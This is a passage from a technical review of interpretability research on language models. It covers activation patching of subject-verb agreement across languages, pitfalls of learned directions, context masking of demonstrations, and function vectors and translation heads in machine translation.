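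The first demonstration comes soon after the marker, so its large contribution in Zaranis and colleagues' results could be a similar effect. The task description came even earlier and contributed very little, so being near the start isn't enough to produce a large contribution. But few words in a task description help to predict a translation, so a better test would put an equally long pair of unrelated sentences there.

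### Checking an attribution against the model

An attribution is faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when the input changes. The usual test is to remove the words with the highest scores. When Tan and colleagues masked the most relevant tokens in their failure cases, masking about two on average was enough to make the model stop preferring the wrong token. But tracing relevance through the layers still left many mathematical mistakes unexplained. In their example, a model chose the wrong digit after computing a power, and they suspect the cause lies in individual neurons.

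Removing words is a poor test for grammatical roles because it can leave a clause incomplete, as in "the woman closes the", which has no object. Replacing a word keeps the clause intact. If "window" causes the high logit of "pencere", changing it to "door" should raise the logit of "kapı" above that of "pencere" without changing the order of object and verb. If "closes" strongly influences that order, replacing it with "opens" should have little effect, since both verbs take an object. Using an intransitive verb such as "sleeps" in a clause without an object should have a large effect.

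The demonstrations need a separate test, in which a researcher reverses the object and verb in each Turkish translation and measures how far the object-minus-verb difference falls at "kadın". If it falls by 2.0 but the demonstrations' attribution scores total only 0.1, the attribution has missed most of their influence. ALTI-Logit and standard LRP are especially likely to miss it because they treat the attention weights as fixed, and the demonstrations may act mainly by changing which tokens the heads attend to.

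## How subject information reaches the verb

ALTI-Logit traced GPT-2's choice of "has" back to the subject "report". Activation patching can test this kind of attribution by changing the model's hidden states. Researchers have used it most thoroughly to study subject–verb agreement, where the subject's number (singular or plural) has to get from the noun to the position just before the verb. Nearly all of this work uses short prompts in one language, without demonstrations or translation.

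### Patching a singular subject into a plural sentence

Consider "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". They differ in one token. Let *D* be the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". A patching experiment then has four steps:

1. Run the model on the singular sentence and save its hidden states. This is the clean run. Suppose *D* is 3.2.
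2. Run the model on the plural sentence. This is the altered run. Suppose *D* is −2.8.
3. Run the plural sentence again, but after one layer, replace the hidden state at one position with the saved state from the clean run. The remaining layers continue from there as usual.
4. Measure *D* again. Suppose it is now 0.2.

The normalized recovery is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closed:

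$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{altered}}} = \frac{0.2 - (-2.8)}{3.2 - (-2.8)} = 0.5$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that the model now prefers "is" as strongly as it did in the clean run. The value can also be negative or greater than 1.

The architecture fixes some of the results. Before the first layer, the two sentences differ only at "key", so a patch there gives a recovery of exactly 1 and a patch anywhere else gives 0. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the state at "cabinet", so a patch there gives 1 and the others give 0. The results between these two points are informative because they show at which layers the recovery shifts from "key" to "cabinet".

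In a very small transformer, subject information can move to the verb position in a single step. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a model with two layers and one head per layer, trained only on agreement in template sentences. Recovery was 0.000 for patches just after the embedding and 1.000 for patches after the second layer's attention. Blocking that layer's attention from the verb position to the subject cut accuracy to about 50% in three of four training runs. In the fourth, some of the information went through the first layer, and accuracy fell sharply only when the researchers blocked this attention in both layers.

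### Whole states, single heads, averages and directions

A hidden state contains much more than number, so replacing all of it shows where the relevant information is but not what form it takes. Researchers therefore use narrower patches as well:

| What the researcher replaces | What goes in its place | What the result tests |
|---|---|---|
| the whole hidden state at one position | the state from the other run | whether the information is there at that layer |
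| the output of one attention head | that head's output in the other run | whether the head carries the information |
| a head or a group of neurons | its average over many sentences | whether the model needs it |
| one direction within a state | the other run's value along that direction | whether the direction alone is enough |

For averages, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, define the necessity of a component as

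$$\text{necessity} = \frac{D - D_{\text{average}}}{D}$$

If replacing a head's output with its average lowers *D* from 3.2 to 0.8, the head's necessity is 0.75. The measure of sufficiency has the same form as *R*. A component is sufficient if copying its activation from the other sentence changes the preference as much as changing the noun does.

Three common ways to remove a component are to replace its output with its average, with zero, or with its output on a randomly chosen sentence. Africa (2025) compares them in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*. Setting the output to zero can also remove a constant that later layers rely on. Africa used the output from a random sentence because the head actually produces it.

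To patch a single direction, let *h* be the state in the altered run, $h_{\text{clean}}$ the state in the clean run, and *a* a vector of length 1. The patched state is

$$h' = h + (a \cdot h_{\text{clean}} - a \cdot h)\,a$$

With *a* = (1, 0), *h* = (2, 5) and $h_{\text{clean}}$ = (−1, 3), the result is (−1, 5). The first number comes from the clean run and the second doesn't change. Researchers can choose *a* by looking at how the states vary, or they can train it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts *a* until the patched model predicts the other sentence's verb.

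### One head in English and Spanish

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traces the subject's number (singular or plural) through Gemma 2B, a Google model. Its English sentences put a relative clause between the subject and the verb. In one pair, the subject was an executive or executives who had embarrassed someone, and the model had to choose between "has" and "have".

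In the early layers, patching the subject's state was enough to change the verb. The subject's grammatical number then reached the last position at layer 13, mostly through head 7 (L13H7). This head's outputs for singular and plural subjects separated along the direction in which they varied most.

Neuron 2069 in the feed-forward layer that follows accounted for most of that layer's direct effect on the verb. Its value can be positive or negative. The head's output lowered this value when the subject was singular and raised it when the subject was plural. Negative values increased the scores of verbs like "is" and "has", and positive values increased those of verbs like "are" and "were".

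The same head had the largest role in Spanish. To find out whether it carried the same signal there, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction *p* from the English sentences and added it to the head's output in Spanish ones:

$$\text{output}' = \text{output} \pm \alpha p$$

Adding *p* made the model choose plural Spanish verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. The other likely next words stayed mostly the same. The researchers chose the multiplier α using separate sentences to get a suitable effect, so the experiment shows that the direction can change the verb's number, but not how strongly the head normally uses it.

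L13H7 attended broadly to the sentence, while a later head, L17H4, attended mainly to the subject noun. By the middle layers, the states at "that" and at the verb after it also depended on the subject's number, so L13H7 could have collected the number from those words. McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS also suggested that grammatical information is spread across tokens, since changing a word's role usually required changing the states at several of them.

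Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar head in Gemma 7B and another in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the Spanish preference for both singular and plural subjects, but completely reversed it only for plural ones. English and Spanish both mark agreement and are fairly closely related, so this is a favorable case for sharing between languages.

### Neurons, features and routes in Pythia

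In the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models, Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head formed the main pathway for subject-verb agreement. The same components also handled agreement in other sentence structures and in ordinary text from Wikipedia. As in Gemma, the head carried the subject's number (singular or plural) along one dimension.

The head that did this changed during training. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, the model already chose the right verb for both members of 99.0% of the sentence pairs. Two heads carried the subject's number then, but a third had replaced them by the end of training. A label like L13H7 therefore identifies a component of one trained model, while the sequence of noun, head, direction and verb neurons recurs.

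In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied a much smaller Pythia model, with 70 million parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an internal vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a long learned list. Nearly all the grammatical number features they found on nouns were active for plurals and inactive for singulars. The model seems to treat singular as the default, and a plural subject mainly suppresses its preference for singular verbs.

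They measured a feature's strength by giving it the value it has in the matching sentence of opposite number. The strength is the resulting change in verb preference, as a share of the normal difference between the two sentences. The preference combined 367 pairs of verb forms, because a feature that affects only "is" and "are" might have more to do with "be" than with number. These are the results for the strongest feature in each model's word embeddings:

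| Model | "The men in the park": plural to singular | Singular to plural | "The men that the dog bites": plural to singular | Singular to plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

All three models had features for plurals but not for singulars. Removing a plural feature had more effect than adding one in Pythia and Gemma, but adding one had more effect in Llama. The strengths of different features aren't separate shares of the total, because their effects overlap. For sentences like "The men in the park", the strengths of the eight features listed for Pythia add up to 3.53, whereas separate shares couldn't add up to more than 1.

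When the subject was far from the verb, attention copied the subject's number to the last token by two routes. One went directly from the noun, and the other went through the token right after the noun, such as "that". When the subject came immediately before the verb, no attention was needed.

### Agreement heads in 29 languages

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive comparison across languages. They tested 29 languages in six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each prompt had the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into the language being tested, and the model had to produce the verb. They patched each head in turn between prompts with different pronouns and calculated *R*. They then compared the resulting map of head effects for each language with the maps for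 other languages in the same model.

Among the 24 languages that change the verb for person or number, including Turkish, the average correlation between maps was 0.59. A correlation of 1 would mean that the heads had proportional effects. The averages for individual contrasts ranged from 0.50 to 0.69. Correlations varied widely between pairs of languages, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish verbs don't change for person or number, so both prompts have the same correct answer and the formula for *R* doesn't work. For comparisons involving these languages, Gidi and colleagues instead measured how much a patch raised the logit of the correct verb. On this measure, the maps of two languages with agreement were much more alike than those of a language with agreement and one without. English fell in between. In all six models, it was closer to the languages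 with agreement when the verb took "-s" than when it had no ending.

The comparison used only the size of each head's effect, not its sign, so a head that promoted the right form in one language and suppressed it in another would count as shared. Even if the signs matched, the head could carry different signals in the two languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's transfer of a direction from English to Spanish is stronger evidence that the signal is shared, though for only two languages.

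The prompts also make agreement unusually easy because the pronoun comes right before the verb and no other noun could be the subject. A head could do well on these prompts by copying the person and number of the nearest pronoun.

### Grammatical features during translation

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features instead of shared heads. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya-23 8B. They also trained probes for properties such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages, and selected the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

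For a given property, the selected features overlapped by up to 50% across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Removing every feature that at least two languages shared lowered the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

Those results come from probes. Brinkmann and colleagues then changed features while the models translated among English, French, German and Turkish. Each time the model generated a new token, they set one feature at the last token to a multiple of its highest normal value. This often changed present tense to past, or singular to plural, without affecting other properties. For some properties, changing a single feature was often not enough.

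The researchers tuned the settings for each property and language, and some translations degenerated into nonsense. They used their own probes to judge whether a translation had changed, so the test isn't fully independent. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the generated text, which suggests that the model can represent a property one way but use a different representation when it writes.

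Even so, this is the only one of these experiments that involves translation, and Turkish is one of its languages. It shows that a model can use some of the same features to express number or tense in different target languages. It didn't test whether features for subject and object are also shared across languages.

### Translating with and without agreement

When the target language marks agreement, the model may not need the source sentence to make the verb agree with its subject. "The women close the window" is "las mujeres cierran la ventana" in Spanish. Once the model has written "las mujeres", the plural subject is in the Spanish text, and the circuit it uses for ordinary Spanish can supply the plural verb "cierran". This would also work if the source were Chinese, which has no verb agreement, but the model would have to determine the number earlier, when writing the subject.

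The source sentence matters more when the translation leaves out the subject. In Turkish, "Mehmedi gördüm" ("I saw Mehmet") and "Mehmedi gördük" ("we saw Mehmet") differ only in the verb's last letter. The English verb is "saw" in both, so the information about the subject has to come from the English pronoun.

A researcher could test whether the model uses the same agreement circuit across languages by patching states or head outputs between the "I" and "we" versions of the prompt and measuring the preference for "gördüm" over "gördük". The circuit would be shared if the heads that handle agreement within Turkish also had the largest effects here. Gidi and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it is shared, because English sentences involved less of the shared circuitry when the model had no verb ending to choose.

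A model translating into Swedish doesn't need the subject's number to choose the verb form, so a patch that changes the number could have no effect on the verb even if the model has identified the subject correctly.

### Number is not the role

Number is a property of the subject, not the role of subject. "Women" is as plural in "the child sees the women" as in "the women see the child". What can show that a model uses the role is that it takes the number from the right noun, and this requires sentences in which another noun has a different number:

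| Text so far | Correct verb | Its subject | Distracting noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets | is | key | cabinets |
| The lawyers that the minister | sees | minister | lawyers |
| The lawyers that the minister sees | are | lawyers | minister |

A model that always used the first noun would get the second example wrong, and one that used the nearest noun would get the other two wrong.

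Language models handle such sentences less reliably than simple ones and take longer in training to reach their best performance on them. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), which reviews these findings, notes that they may mean models rely on specific patterns or surface cues instead of a general rule. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia 1B still made errors at the end of training, when its accuracy had slipped from 99.0% to 94.8%. The errors were on sentences whose distracting noun had the opposite number from the subject.

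Solinsky and Pakhomov found a mechanism for one kind of error. In the smallest Pythia model, the route through "that" spreads a plural signal from the main subject across the whole relative clause. In "The lawyers that the minister", the signal is therefore present at "minister", where the model should choose a singular verb. Removing the responsible feature from the last token eliminated much of the distraction. The reverse case, "The lawyer that the ministers", caused less trouble, as expected if the model marks only plurals.

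The spread is useful for the main verb, which comes later and must agree in number with "lawyers". But it also means a plural signal at some position doesn't identify the subject of the next verb. A probe that found "plural" at "minister" would be detecting information about a different clause.

The studies above explain how a head copies a noun's number much better than how it selects that noun, the step that depends most directly on grammatical role. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected a head's query at the last token and its key at the subject to share a feature for "subject", but they couldn't find one. They took one important head and removed each of 1,024 features from its query in turn. About 11.0% of these removals weakened the link between subject and verb by more than half, compared with 11.6% when they removed random vectors.

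Another study is more relevant to how models track objects. In "It was the boy that the man liked", the object comes before its verb, so the sentence can end at "liked". In "It was clear that the man liked", an object still has to follow. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used DAS to learn a direction that switches a model between these two expectations. They did this for seven constructions, including questions and relative clauses.

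Directions learned from some of the constructions also worked on others. They had much less effect on agreement, even in sentences such as "The boys that the man liked", which also contain a fronted object. This suggests that Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters represent whether a verb's object has already appeared at least partly separately from the subject's number. The experiment doesn't show whether the directions identify which noun is the object.

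### Backup components and unnatural states

Patching one component at a time can miss redundant components. Suppose two heads carry the subject's number, and either alone can fully activate the neurons that determine the verb. Averaging out one head leaves *D* at 3.2, so each head has a necessity of 0, even though averaging out both would bring *D* to 0. A milder case occurred in the fourth training run of the two-layer transformer. Researchers can detect such redundancy only by patching components together.

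Africa searched GPT-2 Small for a minimal set of agreement heads by adding one head at a time. For plural subjects, 23 heads reached an accuracy of 0.53, compared with 0.88 for the full model. When the prompts combined all the variations, including negation, past tense and irregular verbs, the search needed 125 of the model's 144 heads to reach 0.80, compared with 1.00 for the full model. Africa suggests that such a search can overlook heads that matter only in combination and heads that lower the model's confidence in the right answer. L17H7 in Gemma 2B, for example, lowers the model's confidence in the correct verb form.

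Patching can also create states that no sentence would produce. If a researcher puts the singular state for "key" into the plural sentence at layer 10, the states at "to the cabinet" still contain what they received from "keys" in the first ten layers. The later layers then process a mixture of both sentences. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example from a sentiment task, where patching two words in the middle layers of Pythia 410M changed the output 120% to 122% as much as replacing the entire input did.

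### Why a learned direction can have too much effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz mainly examine a problem with directions learned by methods like DAS. Patching one such direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state, even though the whole state includes that direction. They show that the extra effect comes largely from how DAS chooses the direction, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the direction isolates the concept better.

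Let Δ be the difference between the hidden states in the two runs, and let *w* be the gradient of *D*, which gives the effect on *D* of a small change in each number of the state. If the changes are small enough for this approximation, patching the whole state changes *D* by *w* · Δ. Patching only the direction *a* changes it by

$$e(a) = (w \cdot a)(a \cdot \Delta)$$

In their two-dimensional example, Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1). The input changes only the first number, but the output depends on both:

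| Patch | Change in the state | Effect on *D* |
|---|---|---|
| whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| *a* = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| *a* halfway between Δ and *w* | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |

The third patch has the largest effect because it changes the second number, which the input never changes. Training that rewards a larger effect favors this direction, although (1, 0) represents the real difference between the inputs more accurately.

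An extreme case is *w* = (0, 1). The output then doesn't depend on the first number, which is the only one the input changes, so patching the whole state has no effect. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and *w* still has an effect of 0.5, because it turns part of the change in the first number into a change in the second, which does affect the output. Researchers call this activating a dormant pathway.

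The same problem arises in practice with number agreement. Tanyel and Ayvaz used sentence pairs that differed only in the subject's number and learned directions in the final hidden state, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the sentence. In each of 14 models, the median effect of the learned directions was between 1.20 and 2.14 times the effect of changing the sentence. The ratio was reliably above 1 in all 84 combinations of model and task. Across their wider set of tasks, training the direction to match the true effect instead of favoring a larger one brought its effect to within 3.0% of the true effect in the median case.

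In six smaller models, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, patching the direction changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant effect, but these changes were usually small. Keeping the attention weights at their original values removed 58% of the total amount by which the direction's effect exceeded the whole state's. A learned direction can therefore make the last token attend to a word it would otherwise have ignored. In an agreement study, this could look like evidence that the model takes the grammatical number from that word.

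The problem affects some results more than others. Ferrando and Costa-jussà derived their direction from the head's outputs without training it to change the verb, although they chose how strongly to apply it. Boguraev and colleagues used DAS in the form that produces the excess. But their main finding comes from comparing the same directions across constructions, which is probably safer than relying on the size of any one effect.

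Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside every effect of patching a learned direction at the same location. If the learned direction has a larger effect, the excess shouldn't count as stronger evidence. If only the learned direction has an effect, it isn't evidence that the model uses that location. Repeating the patch with attention weights held fixed then shows how much of the effect depends on changes in those weights.

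For translation, the two source sentences could be "the woman sees the child" and "the child sees the woman". Before the first Turkish word, the model should give "kadın" (woman) the higher probability for the first sentence and "çocuk" (child) for the second. Suppose that replacing the whole state at the end of the source sentence closes 20% of the gap between the model's outputs for the two sentences, while replacing only the part along a learned direction closes 90%. The 20% measures what the model passes on from that position, and most of the 90% comes from how the researcher chose the direction.

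## How the demonstrations tell the model which task to perform

The agreement studies used prompts without demonstrations, so they can't show why a model translates into Turkish instead of French, or why it writes the object before the verb. Information about the target language and word order has to get from the demonstrations to the position where the model chooses the next word. Researchers have traced this information by blocking access to the demonstrations partway through the model, and by extracting what the demonstrations contribute and adding it to a prompt without demonstrations. Most of these experiments use pairs of single words, but a few use whole sentences.

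### Hiding the demonstrations from a chosen layer onward

In 2024, Sia, Mueller and Duh, in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, used a method called context masking. It adds a term to the score $s_{ij}$ from which an attention head computes its weight on each earlier position *j*:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(s_{ij} + m_j), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j \text{ is in a demonstration} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

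The researchers masked attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer through the last one, setting the weight on every demonstration token to zero in those layers. Earlier layers can still copy information from the demonstrations into the hidden states of the query sentence and the tokens after it. If the model still translates when the mask starts at layer 16, the first 15 layers have already copied the necessary information.

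The prompts had five English–French demonstrations, marked only with "Q:" and "A:", so nothing named the languages. The researchers scored the output with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. They then looked for the layer after which delaying the mask brought little or no further improvement:

| Model | Layers | Scores level off at about layer |
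|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | 25 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | 15 to 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English to French | 32 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French to English | 32 | 13 |

When the mask started at an early layer, scores were close to zero. As the starting point moved later, scores rose steeply over a few middle layers, and this rise accounted for more than 80% of the best score. In an earlier version of the study by Sia and colleagues, which used the first LLaMA 7B, scores jumped by over 20 BLEU points. The number of demonstrations had little effect on the layer at which scores leveled off.

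The Llama models needed the query sentence until much later layers than the demonstrations. When the mask also covered the query, scores began to rise much later and often leveled off only a few layers before the end. So a model may identify the task, such as translating into French, well before it has finished processing the sentence it has to translate.

These are small models from 2021 to 2024, and the layer numbers won't carry over to newer ones. The results also reveal little about word order, because English and French both usually put the verb between the subject and the object, and a BLEU score doesn't separate word-order errors from other errors. In English-to-Turkish translation, masking at the right layer might make the model write Turkish words in English order, which would show that it picks up the language before the word order.

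### Picking up two rules at different depths

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, found that kind of separation in tasks that combine two steps. In one of their 15 tasks, the model has to find a word's opposite and capitalize it, so "fast" becomes "Slow". The five demonstrations show only the final answers. When the researchers hid the demonstrations from an intermediate layer onward, the model could produce "slow" but not "Slow". When they hid them only from a later layer onward, it produced "Slow". As the starting layer moved later, accuracy on the intermediate answer fell and accuracy on the final answer rose. The pattern appeared across tasks in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

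They also tested whether the model represents each step separately. They averaged the final token's hidden state over many two-step prompts and inserted the average into a prompt for only one of the steps, with no demonstrations. They measured the effect as normalized recovery, the share of the benefit of real demonstrations that the average restored at the best layer.

One task was to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish. In Llama 3.1 8B, the state from this task had a strength of 0.91 for finding opposites and 0.45 for translating into Spanish. The average over the tasks was 0.66. A single state can therefore contain two rules, and one of them may be much easier to reuse than the other. These tasks don't include sentences, so they can't show whether a model learns "Turkish" and "object before verb" separately.

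### Building a function vector

Masking shows when the model has picked up the task, but not which components carry it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that carry it and combined their outputs into a single vector. Suppose the task is translating English words into French, and the prompt is "green, vert; red, rouge; yellow", which should continue with "jaune". The construction has these steps:

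1. Run the model on many intact prompts and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average for head *j* in layer ℓ $\bar a_{\ell j}$.
2. Corrupt the demonstrations by shuffling the answers, as in "green, rouge; red, vert; yellow".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
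4. Repeat this for every head and many prompts, and select the heads with the largest average effect.
5. Add up the selected heads' average outputs from step 1.

The causal effect in step 3 is

$$\mathrm{CIE}_{\ell j} = P(\text{jaune} \mid \text{shuffled},\ a_{\ell j} \leftarrow \bar a_{\ell j}) - P(\text{jaune} \mid \text{shuffled})$$

If the probability of "jaune" is 0.10 in the shuffled prompt and 0.35 after the replacement, the head's effect is 0.25. With *A* as the set of selected heads, the function vector is

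$$v = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in A} \bar a_{\ell j}$$

To use *v*, a researcher adds it to the hidden state at one layer in a prompt without demonstrations. If the model then translates "yellow", the vector has replaced the demonstrations.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) vary some of these steps in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. They scored each head on 37 tasks, with 100 prompts per task, and averaged the results. This identifies heads that are useful for many tasks. A related method, the task vector, uses the whole hidden state instead of the outputs of selected heads (*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, 2026).

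Shuffling the answers breaks the match between each English word and its translation, but the answers are all still French words, so they still indicate the target language. A head that carries only the information "French" may therefore have little effect in step 3, and the selection could miss it.

### One translation vector for several languages

In April 2026, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, tested whether a translation vector works for languages other than the one it came from. They built separate vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya. They then added each vector to prompts containing an English word but no demonstrations. To keep the vector in proportion to the hidden state, they scaled it:

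$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

For example, if *v* = (3, 4), its length is 5 and its direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the hidden state has length 10 and α = 0.5, the vector added is (3, 4).

The test used 120 English words and their translations in ten languages. For each language, the researchers ranked every token by probability and checked how far the correct translation moved up when they added the vector. It moved up in all ten languages, mostly when they added the vector in the middle layers. For "password", the tokens that gained the most in Gemma included the Italian "parola", the Spanish "contraseña" and the Russian "пароль".

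The heads behind the vectors were also mostly the same across language pairs. Of the ten highest-ranked, eight appeared for every pair tested in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya. Removing the vector's direction from the hidden states made correct translations rank lower, including in languages that weren't used to compute the vector, but changed general benchmark scores by at most 1 or 2 points.

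Moving up the ranking is a weak form of success because, as Laiyk and colleagues note, a token that rises from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 is still far from becoming the model's answer. The way they built the vectors may also explain part of the result. The shuffled prompts kept the target language, so the method favored heads that match meanings over heads that specify a language.

### Separate heads for language and meaning

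*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) used two different corruptions to separate these functions in whole-sentence translation. Its prompts had five demonstrations marked with "Q:" and "A:", and no instructions. The 20 translation directions were from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof, and back. The paper tested Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Llama 2 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

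The first corruption replaced the translations in the demonstrations with correct translations into assorted other languages. The meanings still matched, but the prompt no longer indicated the target language. The second replaced them with unrelated sentences in the right language, so that the language was clear but the meanings no longer matched. The researchers then put each head's average output from intact prompts into a corrupted prompt and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next token:

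$$\Delta = \log P(y \mid \text{corrupted, patched}) - \log P(y \mid \text{corrupted})$$

They called the heads that repaired the first kind of prompt language heads, and those that repaired the second kind translation heads.

A sentence has many tokens, so they also had to choose where to measure. They appended the beginning of the correct translation to both the intact and the corrupted prompt, adding one token at a time, and picked the point where the model's predictions for the two prompts differed most. The choice mattered little in large models, where measuring at the first word of the translation identified many of the same heads.

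In each direction, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same heads across directions. In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of translation heads had a Jaccard index of 0.13. This is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. If each set had 100 heads, about 23 would be in both:

$$\frac{23}{100 + 100 - 23} \approx 0.13$$

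The two sets of heads are mostly separate, but they overlap more than they would by chance. Two random selections of 5% of the heads would have only about 5% of their members in common.

The researchers next tried to make the model translate without demonstrations or instructions. The prompt contained only the source sentence between "Q:" and "A:". At each new token, they added each selected head's average output to the hidden state at that head's layer. With about 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads, Gemma 3 12B translated about as well as it did with a written instruction naming both languages. It translated poorly when they used only one of the two groups.

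When the prompt contained instructions, setting the same heads to zero did much more damage than setting the same number of random heads to zero, which showed that the model relies on them. When Gemma translated out of English, removing 1% of the language heads made it switch between languages within a sentence. Removing translation heads caused a slower decline, with some poor translations and many repetitions of the source. When Gemma translated into English, the translation heads mattered more, and the output stayed in English whichever group was removed, probably because English is the model's default.

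Steering with a language vector from one translation direction and a translation-head vector from another worked about as well as taking both from the same direction, except when Wolof was involved. The average outputs of the top translation head mostly had cosine similarities of 0.7 to 0.9 across directions. Those of the top language head were highly similar when the directions shared a target language. Otherwise their similarity was mostly near zero, except for a few pairs of related target languages such as Spanish and Portuguese.

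The output layer gives a rough idea of what the vectors contain. When the researchers applied it to the top language head's output in Gemma 3 4B, the French vector favored "French" and "Québec", and the Swahili one favored "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The translation head's vectors favored unrelated tokens in many scripts.

Lasnier and colleagues compared their lists with the heads that Zhang and colleagues had found important for translating single words from English to Chinese in Llama 2 7B. Four of the top five were language heads, but the most important one had almost no effect on sentences. Other researchers had identified heads in a Qwen model that align each translated word with its source word, and these were in neither group. Recognizing the task and finding the next word to translate may therefore depend on different heads.

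### How several demonstrations combine

A function vector averages over many prompts, which hides how the demonstrations within one prompt work together. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how the demonstrations interact in Gemma 2 2B on five tasks with short answers, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. None involved translation. They blocked information flow between chosen positions by replacing what one receives from another with values from a prompt of random words.

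In the simplest possible route, each answer collects information from its own question, so that "Paris" combines with "France", and the last token then collects information from all the answers. With only these connections, the model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the capital-city and capitalization tasks. When demonstrations could also receive information from earlier ones, accuracy with ten demonstrations reached at least 90% of normal on all five tasks. Information moved between demonstrations mainly in the lower half of the layers, and from the answers to the last token mainly in the middle and upper layers. Most function-vector heads took part in moving information to the last token.

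The last token seems to collect the rule rather than the particular words. Replacing the information from the answers with information from other correct country–capital pairs did not harm accuracy, but using mismatched pairs, such as France and London, destroyed performance. In a task that matched athletes with their sports, however, any athlete paired with any sport was enough.

The heads also didn't attend more to demonstrations that resembled the query. Classic induction heads, by contrast, find an earlier match for the current item and raise the probability of what followed it. So in a translation prompt, a demonstration about windows may not get extra attention just because the query mentions a window.

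The exchange of information between demonstrations mattered most when some were ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so that pair fits both "form the past tense" and "copy the word". When seven of the ten demonstrations used such verbs, the full model was 95% accurate, but the two-step route alone was 56% accurate. The model resolved the ambiguity by changing the hidden states of the unambiguous demonstrations. Replacing those states with ones from a prompt that had no ambiguous verbs sharply lowered accuracy, but replacing those of the ambiguous demonstrations made little difference.

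Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined the second step more closely in May 2026. They obtained a separate vector $v_i$ for each demonstration by letting the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query. A weighted sum then approximated the vector for the whole prompt:

$$v_{\text{prompt}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

One weight was fitted for each position in the prompt, using many prompts at once. The weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector, and adding it to a prompt without demonstrations recovered most of the real vector's effect.

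When some demonstrations were ambiguous, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. In one past-tense task, three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous. Those three received 32% of the attention on the demonstrations when information couldn't pass between demonstrations, and 61% when it could.

Exchange could help by changing where the heads look or by changing what they copy. Wang and colleagues separated the two by combining queries and keys, which set the attention weights, with values, which determine what a head copies, from runs with and without exchange. Let *F*(*a*, *b*) be the vector's accuracy, where *a* is 1 if the queries and keys come from the run with exchange, and *b* is 1 if the values do. The contribution of the queries and keys is

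$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

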